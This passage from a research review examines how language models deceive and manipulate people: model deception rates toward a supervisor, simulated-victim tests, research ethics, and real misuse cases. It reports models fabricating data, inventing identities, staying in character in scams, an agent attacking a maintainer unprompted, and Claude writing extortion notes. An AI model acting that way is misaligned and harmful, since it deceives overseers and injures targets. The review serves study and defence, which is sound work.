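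Of the 11 models, Claude Sonnet 4 deceived the supervisor least often, in 21% of steps, and an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 did so most often, in 79%. More pressure generally led to more deception. DeepSeek V3.1's rate rose from 21% under low pressure to 48% under the most severe pressure. GPT-4o's rate also rose, but it fell again at the highest level, where the model tended to remind itself to be honest.

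Some lies grew out of smaller lapses. In one run, a Qwen model cited files from earlier tasks without saying so, and the supervisor approved the report. In the next task, the model made up a statistic and attributed it to a file that didn't contain it. A judge who saw only the step after each event missed some of the deception. For the four models compared, reading the whole history raised the measured deception rate by 7 percentage points on average, and by almost 13 for GPT-4o. Judges of manipulation campaigns would probably need the full history even more, since the early messages can be innocent.

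The marking was more reliable than in CogManip. The judge and human experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 on 155 steps, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is still hard to tell a lie from a mistake. The judge treated invented figures as deception when the model stood to gain from them, but models also invent figures when nothing is at stake. Models that needed more attempts to satisfy the supervisor had higher deception rates, which suggests that some of what the judge counted as deception was poor work.

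None of these models was trying to manipulate anyone, and the supervisor generally ended up trusting the more deceptive ones less. The supervisor had been told to watch for dishonesty, unlike someone chatting with a new friend, but a manipulator running a month-long campaign would also have to keep many small falsehoods consistent.

### Do simulated targets behave like people?

A few studies have tried the same persuasion on people and on models playing people. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) tested persuasion about environmentally friendly behaviour and found that simulated participants' intentions changed more than real people's. The simulated participants also changed their reports of their past behaviour, which the conversation could not have affected, while real people's reports stayed the same. The likely reason is that models tend to give socially approved answers.

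*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) supports the same conclusion. An ordinary language model playing the target shifted towards the position of even a naive persuader, while a simulator that tracks the target's beliefs with an explicit probability model shifted slightly away. Switching simulators also changed which persuader models performed best. This undermines the common defence that simulated tests rank models correctly even if the absolute numbers are wrong.

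Larger comparisons come from customer service, where researchers use simulated customers to test AI agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators and found that the simulated customers gave consistently more positive feedback. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, so newer models may not solve the problem. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations matched speakers of Indian English and African American English least well. But someone returning a purchase wants the conversation to succeed, so these results may not apply to people deciding whether to trust a stranger.

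The comparisons suggest that simulated targets are usually easier to persuade than real people. Scams may be an exception when the set-up hints at fraud, because models are trained on a great deal of advice about scams and may recognise them sooner than people do. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the victim and identified the scam in 61% of English conversations and 69% of Chinese ones. Simulated compliance rates could therefore be too high or too low, and no published correction converts them into human rates.

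Simulated victims also make mistakes that people wouldn't. In a sample conversation published by Yuan and colleagues, the scammer says hello again in each of its first five messages, and the victim never remarks on it. In Squire's test, Muse sometimes broke off the sale to warn the buyer about scams. In one case the buyer, also played by Muse, treated the warning as a prompt injection (hidden text meant to hijack an AI system), ignored it and paid.

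Other differences appear only across many conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that simulated dialogues can each look realistic but differ as a group from real ones. Each simulated victim in a scam test might seem plausible even if none of them ever got bored, stopped replying for three days or asked a sister for advice.

The manipulator may also behave differently when the victim is simulated. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in simulated conversations than in those with real participants, so measures of the manipulator's own behavior also depend on whether the victim is simulated. A model that suspects a test may also behave better. Squire found signs of such suspicion in 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, mostly from Opus and Kimi. In several cases, the payment address prompted the suspicion because it used a domain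 reserved for examples.

### What the tests are good for

Simulated victims are most useful for testing behaviour that depends mainly on the model, such as whether it refuses to start a scam. Kowal and colleagues checked this by changing both the simulated user and the judge. GPT-4o's attempt rate on the most harmful statements stayed between 56% and 74%, a narrow range compared with the twentyfold difference between victims in the scam study. Developers can therefore use such tests to check each new model before release, including on subjects too dangerous to test on people.

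Tests with simulated victims are also useful for finding specific failures. In Squire's transcripts, models invented an identity to satisfy a wary buyer, and a model privately recognised a scam but carried on. One clear case is enough to show that a model can do either, and developers can then look for the same behaviour elsewhere.

Researchers comparing how persuasive different models are should at least test them all on the same simulated victims. In Squire's design, each model sold to a copy of itself, so a high payment rate could mean a skilled seller or a gullible buyer. She suggests using the same buyer for every model in future tests. Using several different buyers would be better still, since a ranking that changes with the buyer is little evidence of the sellers' skill.

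Success rates against simulated victims need to be compared with results from people before anyone uses them to predict losses. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) shows that this is possible for small sums. Its human participants played MakeMePay, an OpenAI game in which a con artist tries to talk someone out of money. Researchers normally run the game between two models. Testing the same manipulators against both models and people would show how much the results differ, at least for short conversations with little at stake.

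## How can targeted manipulation be measured without harming people?

The most informative test of a manipulation campaign would have an agent approach people who did not know about the experiment, spend weeks winning their trust, and then try to take their savings. No ethics board should allow this. Even if the researchers returned the money, the targets would still lose someone they had thought was a friend. Akbulut and colleagues argue that causing real harm in an experiment on people is indefensible, and cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics. Researchers therefore test milder versions, which makes their results harder to apply to real campaigns.

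### What an ethics board can approve

Ethics boards normally require informed consent, meaning that people learn what a study involves and what could go wrong before they agree to take part. This makes manipulation research difficult, because someone who knows that a new friend is a bot with a hidden aim will behave differently. Boards sometimes permit authorised deception instead. Participants agree to join knowing that the researchers are withholding something, and the researchers explain what they withheld in a debriefing afterwards.

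The week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues used this arrangement. Their board accepted that telling participants about the AI would have ruined the experiment and that no honest design could replace it. It required an immediate debriefing, after which participants could have their data deleted. It also judged the risk minimal, meaning no greater than that of everyday online messaging, where people often can't be sure who they are talking to. That standard leaves a lot to judgement, because everyday messaging includes messages from scammers, and a board that took the comparison literally could approve almost any experiment.

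Boards can also overlook a harm because nobody lists it. *Experiments in Social Media (2019)* describes how James Fowler, a researcher in San Diego, got permission in 2010 to run a voter turnout experiment on Facebook without users' consent. In his application, he called the risk minimal and named loss of confidentiality as the main concern. The paper accepts his argument that asking for consent might have changed whether people voted, but says he should have listed the possibility of changing election results as a risk. An assessment of a manipulation study could similarly cover data leaks and upsetting messages but omit damage to people's trust in each other.

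Some studies avoid deception. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent statement warned that some information might be inaccurate. Everyone deliberately exposed to potentially false claims received a corrective debriefing before leaving. The consent form for *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users perceive manipulative chatbots, listed emotional manipulation as a risk and let people skip any scenario, though nobody did. Open designs like these work well for studying false claims or people's opinions of a tactic, but they can't show whether an agent could pass as human for a week.

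### Safeguards in practice

Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress and limited the conversations to text, with no links or contact outside the study's chats. Software checked the messages for words that suggested anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant reviewed the chats twice a day. If there had been a moderate warning sign, the researchers would have paused both of the participant's chats, phoned the participant the same day and offered to let them withdraw. If the sign had been serious, they would have ended the participant's involvement and referred them to counselling. The staff rehearsed a high-risk case before the study began.

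The team recorded no distress during the study, which is reassuring about the conversations themselves. But keyword alerts during the week couldn't detect any disappointment that began with the debriefing. In a longer experiment, it would be sensible to add a follow-up call some weeks later.

Akbulut and colleagues reduced the risk by letting participants spend only bonus money, and only on fictional charities, funds and supplements. Afterwards, participants watched a debriefing video and had to pass a quiz on it, which is a better check than a page of text that people can click through. An internal committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, oversaw the work.

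Inventing the charities made the experiment safer, but participants may have donated more readily because they couldn't check them. Anyone who searched for one would have found nothing, so the researchers prohibited participants from leaving the browser window. A real target can look up a charity or ask a friend about it, and these checks are among the best defences against fraud.

Phishing researchers have handled consent in different ways. The volunteers in the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues had agreed to receive marketing emails, while Czybik and colleagues sent phishing emails to university employees who had not agreed to take part and could not withdraw. Neither institution in that larger study had an American-style ethics board, so the team relied on the approvals described earlier, including the elected staff council's. They argued that the added risk was small because the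 employees would have received generic phishing emails in their training anyway. They also read every email before sending it and removed four with inappropriate content.

Employees couldn't withdraw, partly because the staff council wanted clicks to stay anonymous so that no manager could punish someone for a mistake. Letting people remove their data would have required a record of who had clicked. Anonymity also limited what the team could learn. They invited all 498 people who clicked to fill in a survey about why, but only 19 completed it. Czybik and colleagues warn against using their design as a general template. It would be especially hard to justify for a sustained campaign, because employers don't normally train staff by having strangers befriend them for weeks.

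### The Reddit experiment

In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been running undisclosed AI accounts there. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that language models replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. For some of these, another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments to infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, so that the reply could take these traits into account. The system generated 16 possible replies to each post, and a model chose the one to publish.

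*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI comments and found that 43% claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession or a personal experience. The researchers who ran the experiment said they had checked every comment by hand for harmful content, so a person presumably read these claims and allowed them to be posted.

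In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces as *META* (2025), the moderators said that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, that they would have refused permission if asked, and that nobody had agreed to be profiled. Retraction Watch quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. A loss of trust would also affect users who never received an AI reply, so the researchers would have needed the community's agreement as well as individual consent.

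The researchers replied that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, that forum users ask for arguments against their views, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They were right that earlier experiments lacked realism, since paid participants know they are being watched. The need for secrecy explains why they didn't label each comment, but they could still have asked the moderators for permission. A willing forum could have announced that AI would run some accounts for a few months, much as the university in the phishing study warned its staff.

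The university's ethics committee received the project for review in April 2024 and told the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging", according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Its non-binding advice was to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The moderators say that the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the instructions to the models falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

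The experiment also measured manipulation less well than its realism might suggest. In the draft, 18% of personalised replies and 17% of generic ones earned a delta, compared with 3% of human comments. The results for personalised and generic replies are too close to show any benefit from profiling, which was the most intrusive part of the design. The comparison with human comments is also weak, because the AI answered only selected posts, and the researchers excluded more than half of those from the analysis after their authors or others had deleted them. Users also give up nothing by awarding a delta, so it is limited evidence of influence. Most threads in the released archive contain a single AI comment, so the experiment couldn't show whether an agent can build trust over time.

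The draft also says that users never raised concerns about AI-written comments, but a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them. So the lack of concerns from users is better evidence of what individuals notice than of what a platform can detect.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was making formal legal demands. SWI swissinfo.ch reported that a data protection official was also concerned about the profiling. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

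In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the experiment unethical but, as their title indicates, don't want field experiments to stop. If every university refused such work, the companies that run the platforms and sell the models would be the main ones able to do it.

### What the safer tests leave out

The usual substitutes for a real campaign each omit something that affects whether people comply. In the table, "incident data" means records of real scams, such as police reports.

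| Substitute | What it leaves out | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | A good reason to refuse | Compliance too high |
| Small stakes | The fear of a serious loss, and the lure of a large gain | Average compliance probably too high, but losses among the most susceptible people too low |
| Consenting volunteers | The difficulty of getting and keeping a stranger's attention | Compliance too high, unless volunteers expect a trick |
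| Simulated target | Real money, time to reflect and friends to ask | Uncertain, but often too high |
| Incident data | Failed attempts and losses that nobody reports | Success rate too high, number of victims too low |

Most of these biases make manipulation look easier than it is, so a low compliance rate can be more informative than a high one. If an agent can't get people to install a harmless app after a week of friendly conversation, it will probably do worse when it asks the same people for $5,000. An offer of large profits might be an exception, because it gives people a reason to comply that the app doesn't. If half the people install the app, the share who would send the money could still be almost anything.

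Researchers could learn more by varying the stakes within one experiment. For example, they could randomly assign participants to be asked for 50 cents, $5 or $20 from a bonus and measure how quickly compliance falls as the amount rises. Using that trend to predict whether someone would hand over their savings would still be a guess, but a better one than a single small request allows.

Incident data covers losses that no experimenter could ethically cause. But a police report rarely shows how many other people the scammer approached, so a thousand reported losses could come from 2,000 attempts or 2 million. The victim also may not know whether a model wrote the messages.

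### The people whom studies exclude

Volunteers may also be harder to manipulate than the people scammers choose. Gressel and colleagues tried to screen out anyone in severe distress, and Akbulut and colleagues leave the targeting of vulnerable people to future work. This caution is reasonable because someone who is recently bereaved or very lonely may find it harder to weigh the risks of joining, and may be hurt more when the friendship turns out to be false. But scammers look for lonely people, so the people most at risk in a study may also be the most likely victims of a scam.

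An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 5% of people are highly vulnerable and 40% of them would send money to an online friend, while only 1% of everyone else would. The average for the whole population is:

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.95%

A study that excludes the vulnerable group would find a rate of 1%, about a third of the true average. A scammer who could pick out that group would succeed 40% of the time. The study would be accurate about its participants but very misleading about the threat.

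Researchers can narrow this gap without recruiting people in crisis. The test of phishing emails on older adults did this, though its participants, who belonged to a seniors' community or a computer club, were probably less isolated than many scam victims. Researchers could also measure loneliness among volunteers who pass the screening and check whether the lonelier ones comply more often. That would show the direction of the effect, but not its size among the people excluded.

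### How many people would a study need?

Even a perfectly safe design may need more participants than anyone can recruit. Suppose that researchers want to compare compliance with an AI agent and with a human manipulator, using separate groups. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of seeing one that isn't there (a 5% significance level). If the true compliance rates are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about this many people:

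n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For the rates in the week-long experiment, 46% and 18%, the calculation is:

7.84 × (0.248 + 0.148) / 0.28² ≈ 40

So 80 people would be enough. (The earlier figure of about 50 assumes that every participant talks to both partners, which is more efficient but lets people compare the two.) A costly request would probably get much lower rates. For 10% and 5%, the calculation becomes:

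7.84 × (0.090 + 0.048) / 0.05² ≈ 430

The AI still does about twice as well as the human, but the study now needs roughly 860 people. If the success rates were 1% and 0.5%, it would need about 9,400 people, or 4,700 in each group.

Those numbers are manageable for a short online session. For the persuasion quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, the researchers planned for 1,050 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a fairly small effect. But if 860 people each chatted for at least 15 minutes a day over a week, they would spend about 1,500 hours chatting, and half of that time would require a human partner. Reviewing each participant's chats twice a day would take about 12,000 manual checks. If people dropped out as often as they did in the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, about 1,250 would have to start for 860 to finish.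 A month-long study would require over four times as much chatting and checking, and probably have more dropouts.

It is even harder for a developer to show that a model can't manipulate people into large losses. If none of 100 participants complies, the true rate could still be about 3%, because the upper end of the 95% range is roughly three divided by the number of participants. In the invented example at the start, a scammer with very cheap labour could break even when one target in 4,001 pays. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 12,000 participants, none of whom complied.

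Sample size is also an ethical issue, because a study that is too small deceives people without giving a clear answer, and a large one may deceive more people than necessary. Planned interim checks can help by letting researchers stop early when the result is clear. Measuring trust scores also requires fewer participants, since everyone's score contributes information even if hardly anyone complies. But researchers would still have to find out how often people with high trust scores go on to pay.

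### Should researchers publish the details?

A working agent that wins people's trust could be useful to criminals. Gressel and colleagues withheld their agent's code, scam playbook and interview transcripts, but verified researchers can request the code under ethical review. They also told Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about their findings in August 2025. Czybik and colleagues withheld their code too, but published the instructions they gave the models. That compromise is questionable because the instructions are a large part of such a system, although a competent attacker could write similar ones.

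The case for openness is that other researchers can't properly check a result without rebuilding the system that produced it. This matters a great deal because the main evidence on week-long deception comes from 22 people. Companies also need to know what an attack looks like before they can detect it. Scam operations already have training manuals, so a general description would tell experienced criminals little.

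Releasing a tested agent, however, would save a newcomer months of trial and error. Criminals could also learn which tactics to use from a paper that ranks them by how many people complied, and nobody can take the paper back once it is online. The most reasonable course is probably to publish the design, sample and success rates, describe components by what they do, and share working code only with people who have a reason to use it. Access has to be quick and fair, though, or the original team effectively decides who can check its work.

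The Reddit case also raised the question of whether to publish results from an unethical experiment. The moderators argued that publication would encourage others to run similar experiments. Academics depend on publications, so refusing to publish such work deters it. The university initially gave more weight to what the public could learn. Jaidka and Ahmed similarly argue that ignoring such deployments leaves people debating AI persuasion in the abstract.

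Jaidka and Ahmed treated their own study as exempt from ethics review because it analysed public comments written by AI and contained no identifying information. However, the comments were replies to real users, some of whom had been discussing sensitive experiences, so reusing them carries some risk. The results also stayed in circulation after the researchers decided not to publish. When they closed public access to their draft, Retraction Watch replaced the link with a copy it had downloaded.

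## Are criminals and states already using models this way?

Criminals and state-linked groups already use language models to deceive particular people over long periods. In most of the documented cases, the model writes or translates messages and a person decides what to send. A few operations have let models hold conversations on their own. The largest of these, a network of fake dating apps, reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks. None of the cases below shows a model keeping up a relationship for weeks and then taking someone's savings without human help.

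### Models that draft for people

The best evidence from inside the scam industry comes from interviews by Gressel and colleagues. From late 2024 into 2025, they asked 34 of the 145 insiders about AI, and all 34 said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in rough drafts to make them sound more fluent or upper-class, translated messages into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, and had the model draft replies based on the chat so far. Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once.

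Conversation takes up most of the labour in these scams, but nobody reported an operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage. Insiders said the main reason was cost. Gressel and colleagues did see automation spreading through first contact and into early trust-building.

This is good evidence about the compounds as they were in 2025, but weaker evidence that nobody had automated trust-building. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and a gang that used AI agents instead of chat workers would leave few survivors to interview.

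A case from 2026 suggests that at least some compounds hadn't changed much. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around Poipet in Cambodia, that ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Its members used ChatGPT to create personas, write and translate messages, and forge documents. They also used it to make job advertisements for "chatters", so the network clearly hadn't replaced these workers with a model. They kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some of their conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts.

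Scammers outside the compounds can get similar help from ready-made tools. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot whose makers marketed it to romance scammers. The bot gave access to several companies' models, and its makers advertised Claude as the "high EQ" (emotionally intelligent) one. A scammer could ask the bot, for example, to write a compliment for a target. It had more than 10,000 monthly users, but the number of victims and the amount they lost are unknown.

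The same report covers a deception that can last much longer than most romance scams. North Korean operatives used Claude to win remote jobs at technology companies and then keep them. Claude helped them invent career histories, prepare for interviews, write code and answer colleagues. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job. One operative asked what a smiley face meant, and another needed help understanding a message about a picnic.

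Anthropic concludes that these operatives could not write basic code or communicate professionally without AI. If so, this is some of the clearest evidence of uplift in any of the cases, since they could hardly have kept their jobs without help. But Anthropic inferred this from what they asked Claude to do, and people also ask models for help with work they could do themselves. North Korea was already placing workers it had trained for years in foreign companies before these tools existed, so the main gain may be that it can now send many more people with less training.

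### Chatbots that hand over to people

Some scammers let a chatbot start the conversation and bring in people later. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls one such operation "Date Bait". It probably ran from Cambodia and targeted young Indonesian men. Paid social media advertisements for a fake dating and escort service led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked each man what sort of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram.

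On Telegram, the target received both automated messages and messages from human operators using ChatGPT. The receptionist persona became more romantic and sexually explicit, then passed him to a "mentor". The mentor pressed him to complete a series of paid "missions", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit, each costing more than the last. The scammers then invented a large final fee and blocked the man once he had paid as much as he could. They also had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim with an estimate of how much they could get from him in the final demand.

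One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at around 17,000 rupiah to the dollar it is closer to $1,200. The correction affects how to judge the threat, because a scam that takes a month's wages from many people is different from one that takes a few people's life savings.

Date Bait's division of labour is close to that of the scam compounds. The fully automated part did the sorting and small talk, and people were closely involved by the time large payments came up. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already found the same pattern across many kinds of misuse, with banned users mostly adding AI to their existing ways of working. That makes sense for a criminal business that already earns money, since a clumsy AI agent could lose a victim whom workers had spent weeks preparing.

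Another Cambodian operation targeted people who had already lost money to scams. According to OpenAI, it posed as law firms that could recover their losses, and it used ChatGPT mainly to translate messages to and from targets. The operation's advertisements largely selected the targets, because the people who answered had recently lost money and badly wanted it back. A campaign can therefore be very well targeted even if the model only translates.

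### The fake dating apps

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest known case of models running conversations alone. A Chinese app studio targeting users in the United States used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the apps as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

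No operator wrote or approved the personas' messages. The studio instructed the personas never to admit to being automated, to deflect requests for photographs or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visits and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot, so the studio may have better data than any researcher on how often people notice. Anthropic published none of that data.

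The studio still needed people for anything a text model couldn't fake. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to gig workers, who took live video calls and followed users on social media to make the apps seem genuine. For some messages, the workers tapped one of three replies suggested by a smaller model from another company.

How long each relationship lasted is unknown. The totals work out at no more than about 94 messages per person:

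2,360,000 / 25,000 ≈ 94

Over 14 days, that is fewer than seven a day. But the average could describe someone who talked to one persona for the full two weeks or made small talk with ten in one evening. Some people may also have started chatting before the two weeks or continued afterwards.

The total amount taken is unknown too. Users had a limited supply of messages and matches, and bought in-app coins to get more. This probably made automation easier than in romance-baiting, because a persona only had to keep the person chatting and never had to ask for a large sum. The case therefore shows that a model can sustain profitable deception on a large scale, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

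It also shows that the model may be exposed to only a small part of a scheme. Anthropic reports that the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that the payments didn't appear in any conversation. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's private reasoning identified the harm, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude still stayed in character, much as some models carried on with the simulated furniture sales in *I Do Intend to Deliver*.

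### Governments and political groups

State-linked operations tend to choose their targets more narrowly. In one case, Anthropic found an operator aligned with the Chinese government trying to recruit informants in Syria. The operator was looking for people who might have access to Uyghur armed units that had recently joined the Syrian army. Anthropic thinks the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security, but has low confidence in this.

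Claude used messages collected from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels to profile people for signs of financial stress, separation from family or disillusionment, and scored how approachable they seemed. The operator spoke no Arabic. In conversations lasting several days, Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also checked, in the role of an expert, whether the deception was convincing. The operator offered some targets money for reports on the armed units.

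Of these cases, this is the closest to traditional recruitment by an intelligence service, and Claude helped at nearly every stage, though it declined some requests, including one for covert interrogation. A person still ran the conversations, and the report doesn't indicate whether anyone agreed to become an informant. A state could also have hired an Arabic speaker, so the main benefit was probably saving time and money.

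Another probable Chinese operation used a model to draft emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI says the drafts resembled a foreign intelligence service's first approach. They flattered the recipient, described the work vaguely and tried to move quickly to a video call. For one email, the user uploaded screenshots of the target's LinkedIn profile so that the model could personalise the text. A user also asked for help installing software that swaps faces on live video. The case shows intent and preparation, but OpenAI couldn't establish whether anyone sent the emails.

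An Iranian opposition network found a quicker way to gain people's trust by having an AI agent imitate an activist they already knew. Anthropic links the network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled group. The network gave the agent about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts so that it could copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know that an AI was involved. The network also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

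Impersonating a friend skips the stage that takes the longest in a romance scam. It also puts targets in unusual danger, since a person in Iran might tell someone they believe is a trusted activist things that could lead to an arrest. It is unclear how independently the agent worked. It could produce content without a person directing each session, and a committee reviewed the network's output, but the report doesn't specify whether anyone approved individual chat messages. The effect on the contacts' beliefs or actions is also unknown.

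According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking espionage group automated an earlier stage, using AI tools to set up websites, send phishing emails and watch for accounts that the emails had compromised. The human operator mostly adjusted the instructions. The group planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Across its cyber cases, Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, deciding how to profit and reviewing results.

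### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after months of preparation. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) describes how the attack unfolded, based on Binance's report.

In June, an employee on the team that develops the exchange's wallets, which store and trade its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fictitious company, met its supposed chief executive by video, and then downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, nine days before the theft, the hackers used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's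 internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet developers.

The sham interviews were sustained social engineering with an enormous payoff. But the only AI in Binance's account is the company's own tool, which the hackers used after the deception worked. Binance doesn't say whether a model wrote the recruiters' messages, or whether the chief executive on the call was a person, an actor or a synthetic face.

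The hackers didn't need AI for that part either. Fake job interviews are an established technique of North Korean groups. In its 2025 report, Anthropic describes one such campaign, which outside researchers say had compromised more than 140 victims. Its members tried to open Claude accounts in October 2024, but Anthropic banned them before they sent any prompts. The Binance theft is therefore better evidence that patient deception works than that models improve it.

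The table compares the main cases against the four tests set out at the start. "Unknown" means the published accounts don't settle the point.

| Case | Lasted days or longer | Fitted to one person | No human operator | Target gave up something costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam compounds, up to 2025 | Yes, weeks or months | Yes | No | Yes, often tens of thousands of dollars |
| Date Bait | Unknown | Partly | Only at the start | Probably, but amounts unverified |
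| Fake dating apps | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, for the AI personas | Bought coins, total unknown |
| Recruitment in Syria | Yes, several days | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Impersonated activist | Unknown | Yes | Unclear | Unknown |
| Binance | Unknown for the interviews | Probably | No sign of a model in the interviews | Yes, access that led to a $6.3 billion theft |

In the cases with the largest known losses, people did the persuading. This could be because models are still worse at it, or because criminals haven't yet trusted them with their most valuable targets.

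### Agents that act without orders

In all of these cases, somebody wanted the deception to happen. A dispute in February 2026 raised the possibility that an AI agent might attack someone without being told to. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, had rejected a code change submitted by an AI agent. By his account, the agent then researched his background and published a blog post attacking him by name as a gatekeeper.

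The incident is relevant here because the agent used research on a particular person to pressure him. But it didn't try to win his trust, and outsiders can't be sure how much the agent's owner had steered it. We also can't tell from a single dispute how often agents behave like this.

An extortion case in Anthropic's 2025 report shows why it can be hard to separate an agent's own choices from its instructions. A criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude carry out programming tasks, to steal data from at least 17 organisations. The criminal chose the goal, and Claude made many of the tactical decisions. It worked out how much each victim could pay and wrote ransom notes that exploited that victim's particular fears, such as fines from a regulator. In one plan, it suggested threatening individual donors separately.

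This was mostly coercion by the earlier definitions, because it relied on threats. But an agent that can work out whom to threaten and how could also work out whom to befriend. The person who gave it the goal might not have asked for those tactics or known about them.

Developers' threat reports would probably miss most unprompted cases because they start from accounts that break the rules. Investigators might never notice an agent that harasses someone on behalf of a well-meaning owner, so the few known incidents are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is.

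### What incident reports leave out

Each developer sees only what happens on its own systems. The dating-app studio used models from several companies for different jobs, so none of those companies could have seen the whole scheme. An operation can also continue out of the developer's sight after a model refuses to help. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit progress reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Developers can't see what people do with models on their own computers, and more careful attackers have good reason to run them there.

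Even large operations can escape notice for a while. Anthropic found the Telegram bot, which had 10,000 monthly users, after a tip from an independent researcher. OpenAI began investigating the network around Poipet after a lead from WhatsApp. These tips show that sharing information works, but they also suggest that other operations continue because nobody has reported them.

The published cases aren't a representative sample either. Anthropic says its 2026 report covers the most notable and novel misuse, so readers can't use it to estimate how much misuse is automated. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has a larger dataset but a similar problem. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but includes only accounts with enough detail to classify and leaves out fraud that involved no hacking.

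The share of those accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their ratings measure how concerning an account's activity was, not how likely an attack was to succeed. Phishing became somewhat less common in the data over the same period, which could mean that attackers lost interest in AI phishing or moved it to another model.

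Outcomes are even harder to observe, because a developer can see a scammer asking for a message but usually can't see whether the target replied or paid. For Date Bait, OpenAI had to rely on what the scammers typed, which suggested they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify those claims, and workers under pressure to meet quotas may exaggerate their results in status reports to their managers.

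Official loss figures are based on victims' reports and don't separate out the effect of AI. The Utah broadcaster KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* cites FBI data showing that losses to romance scams rose by 38% in 2025, to nearly $1 billion. People over 60 lost more than half of that. The rise works out to about $275 million, from a little over $700 million the year before. Some or all of it may have had other causes, since scammers may have hired more people or more victims may have come forward. Losses might also have fallen without AI, in which case its effect was larger than the whole increase.

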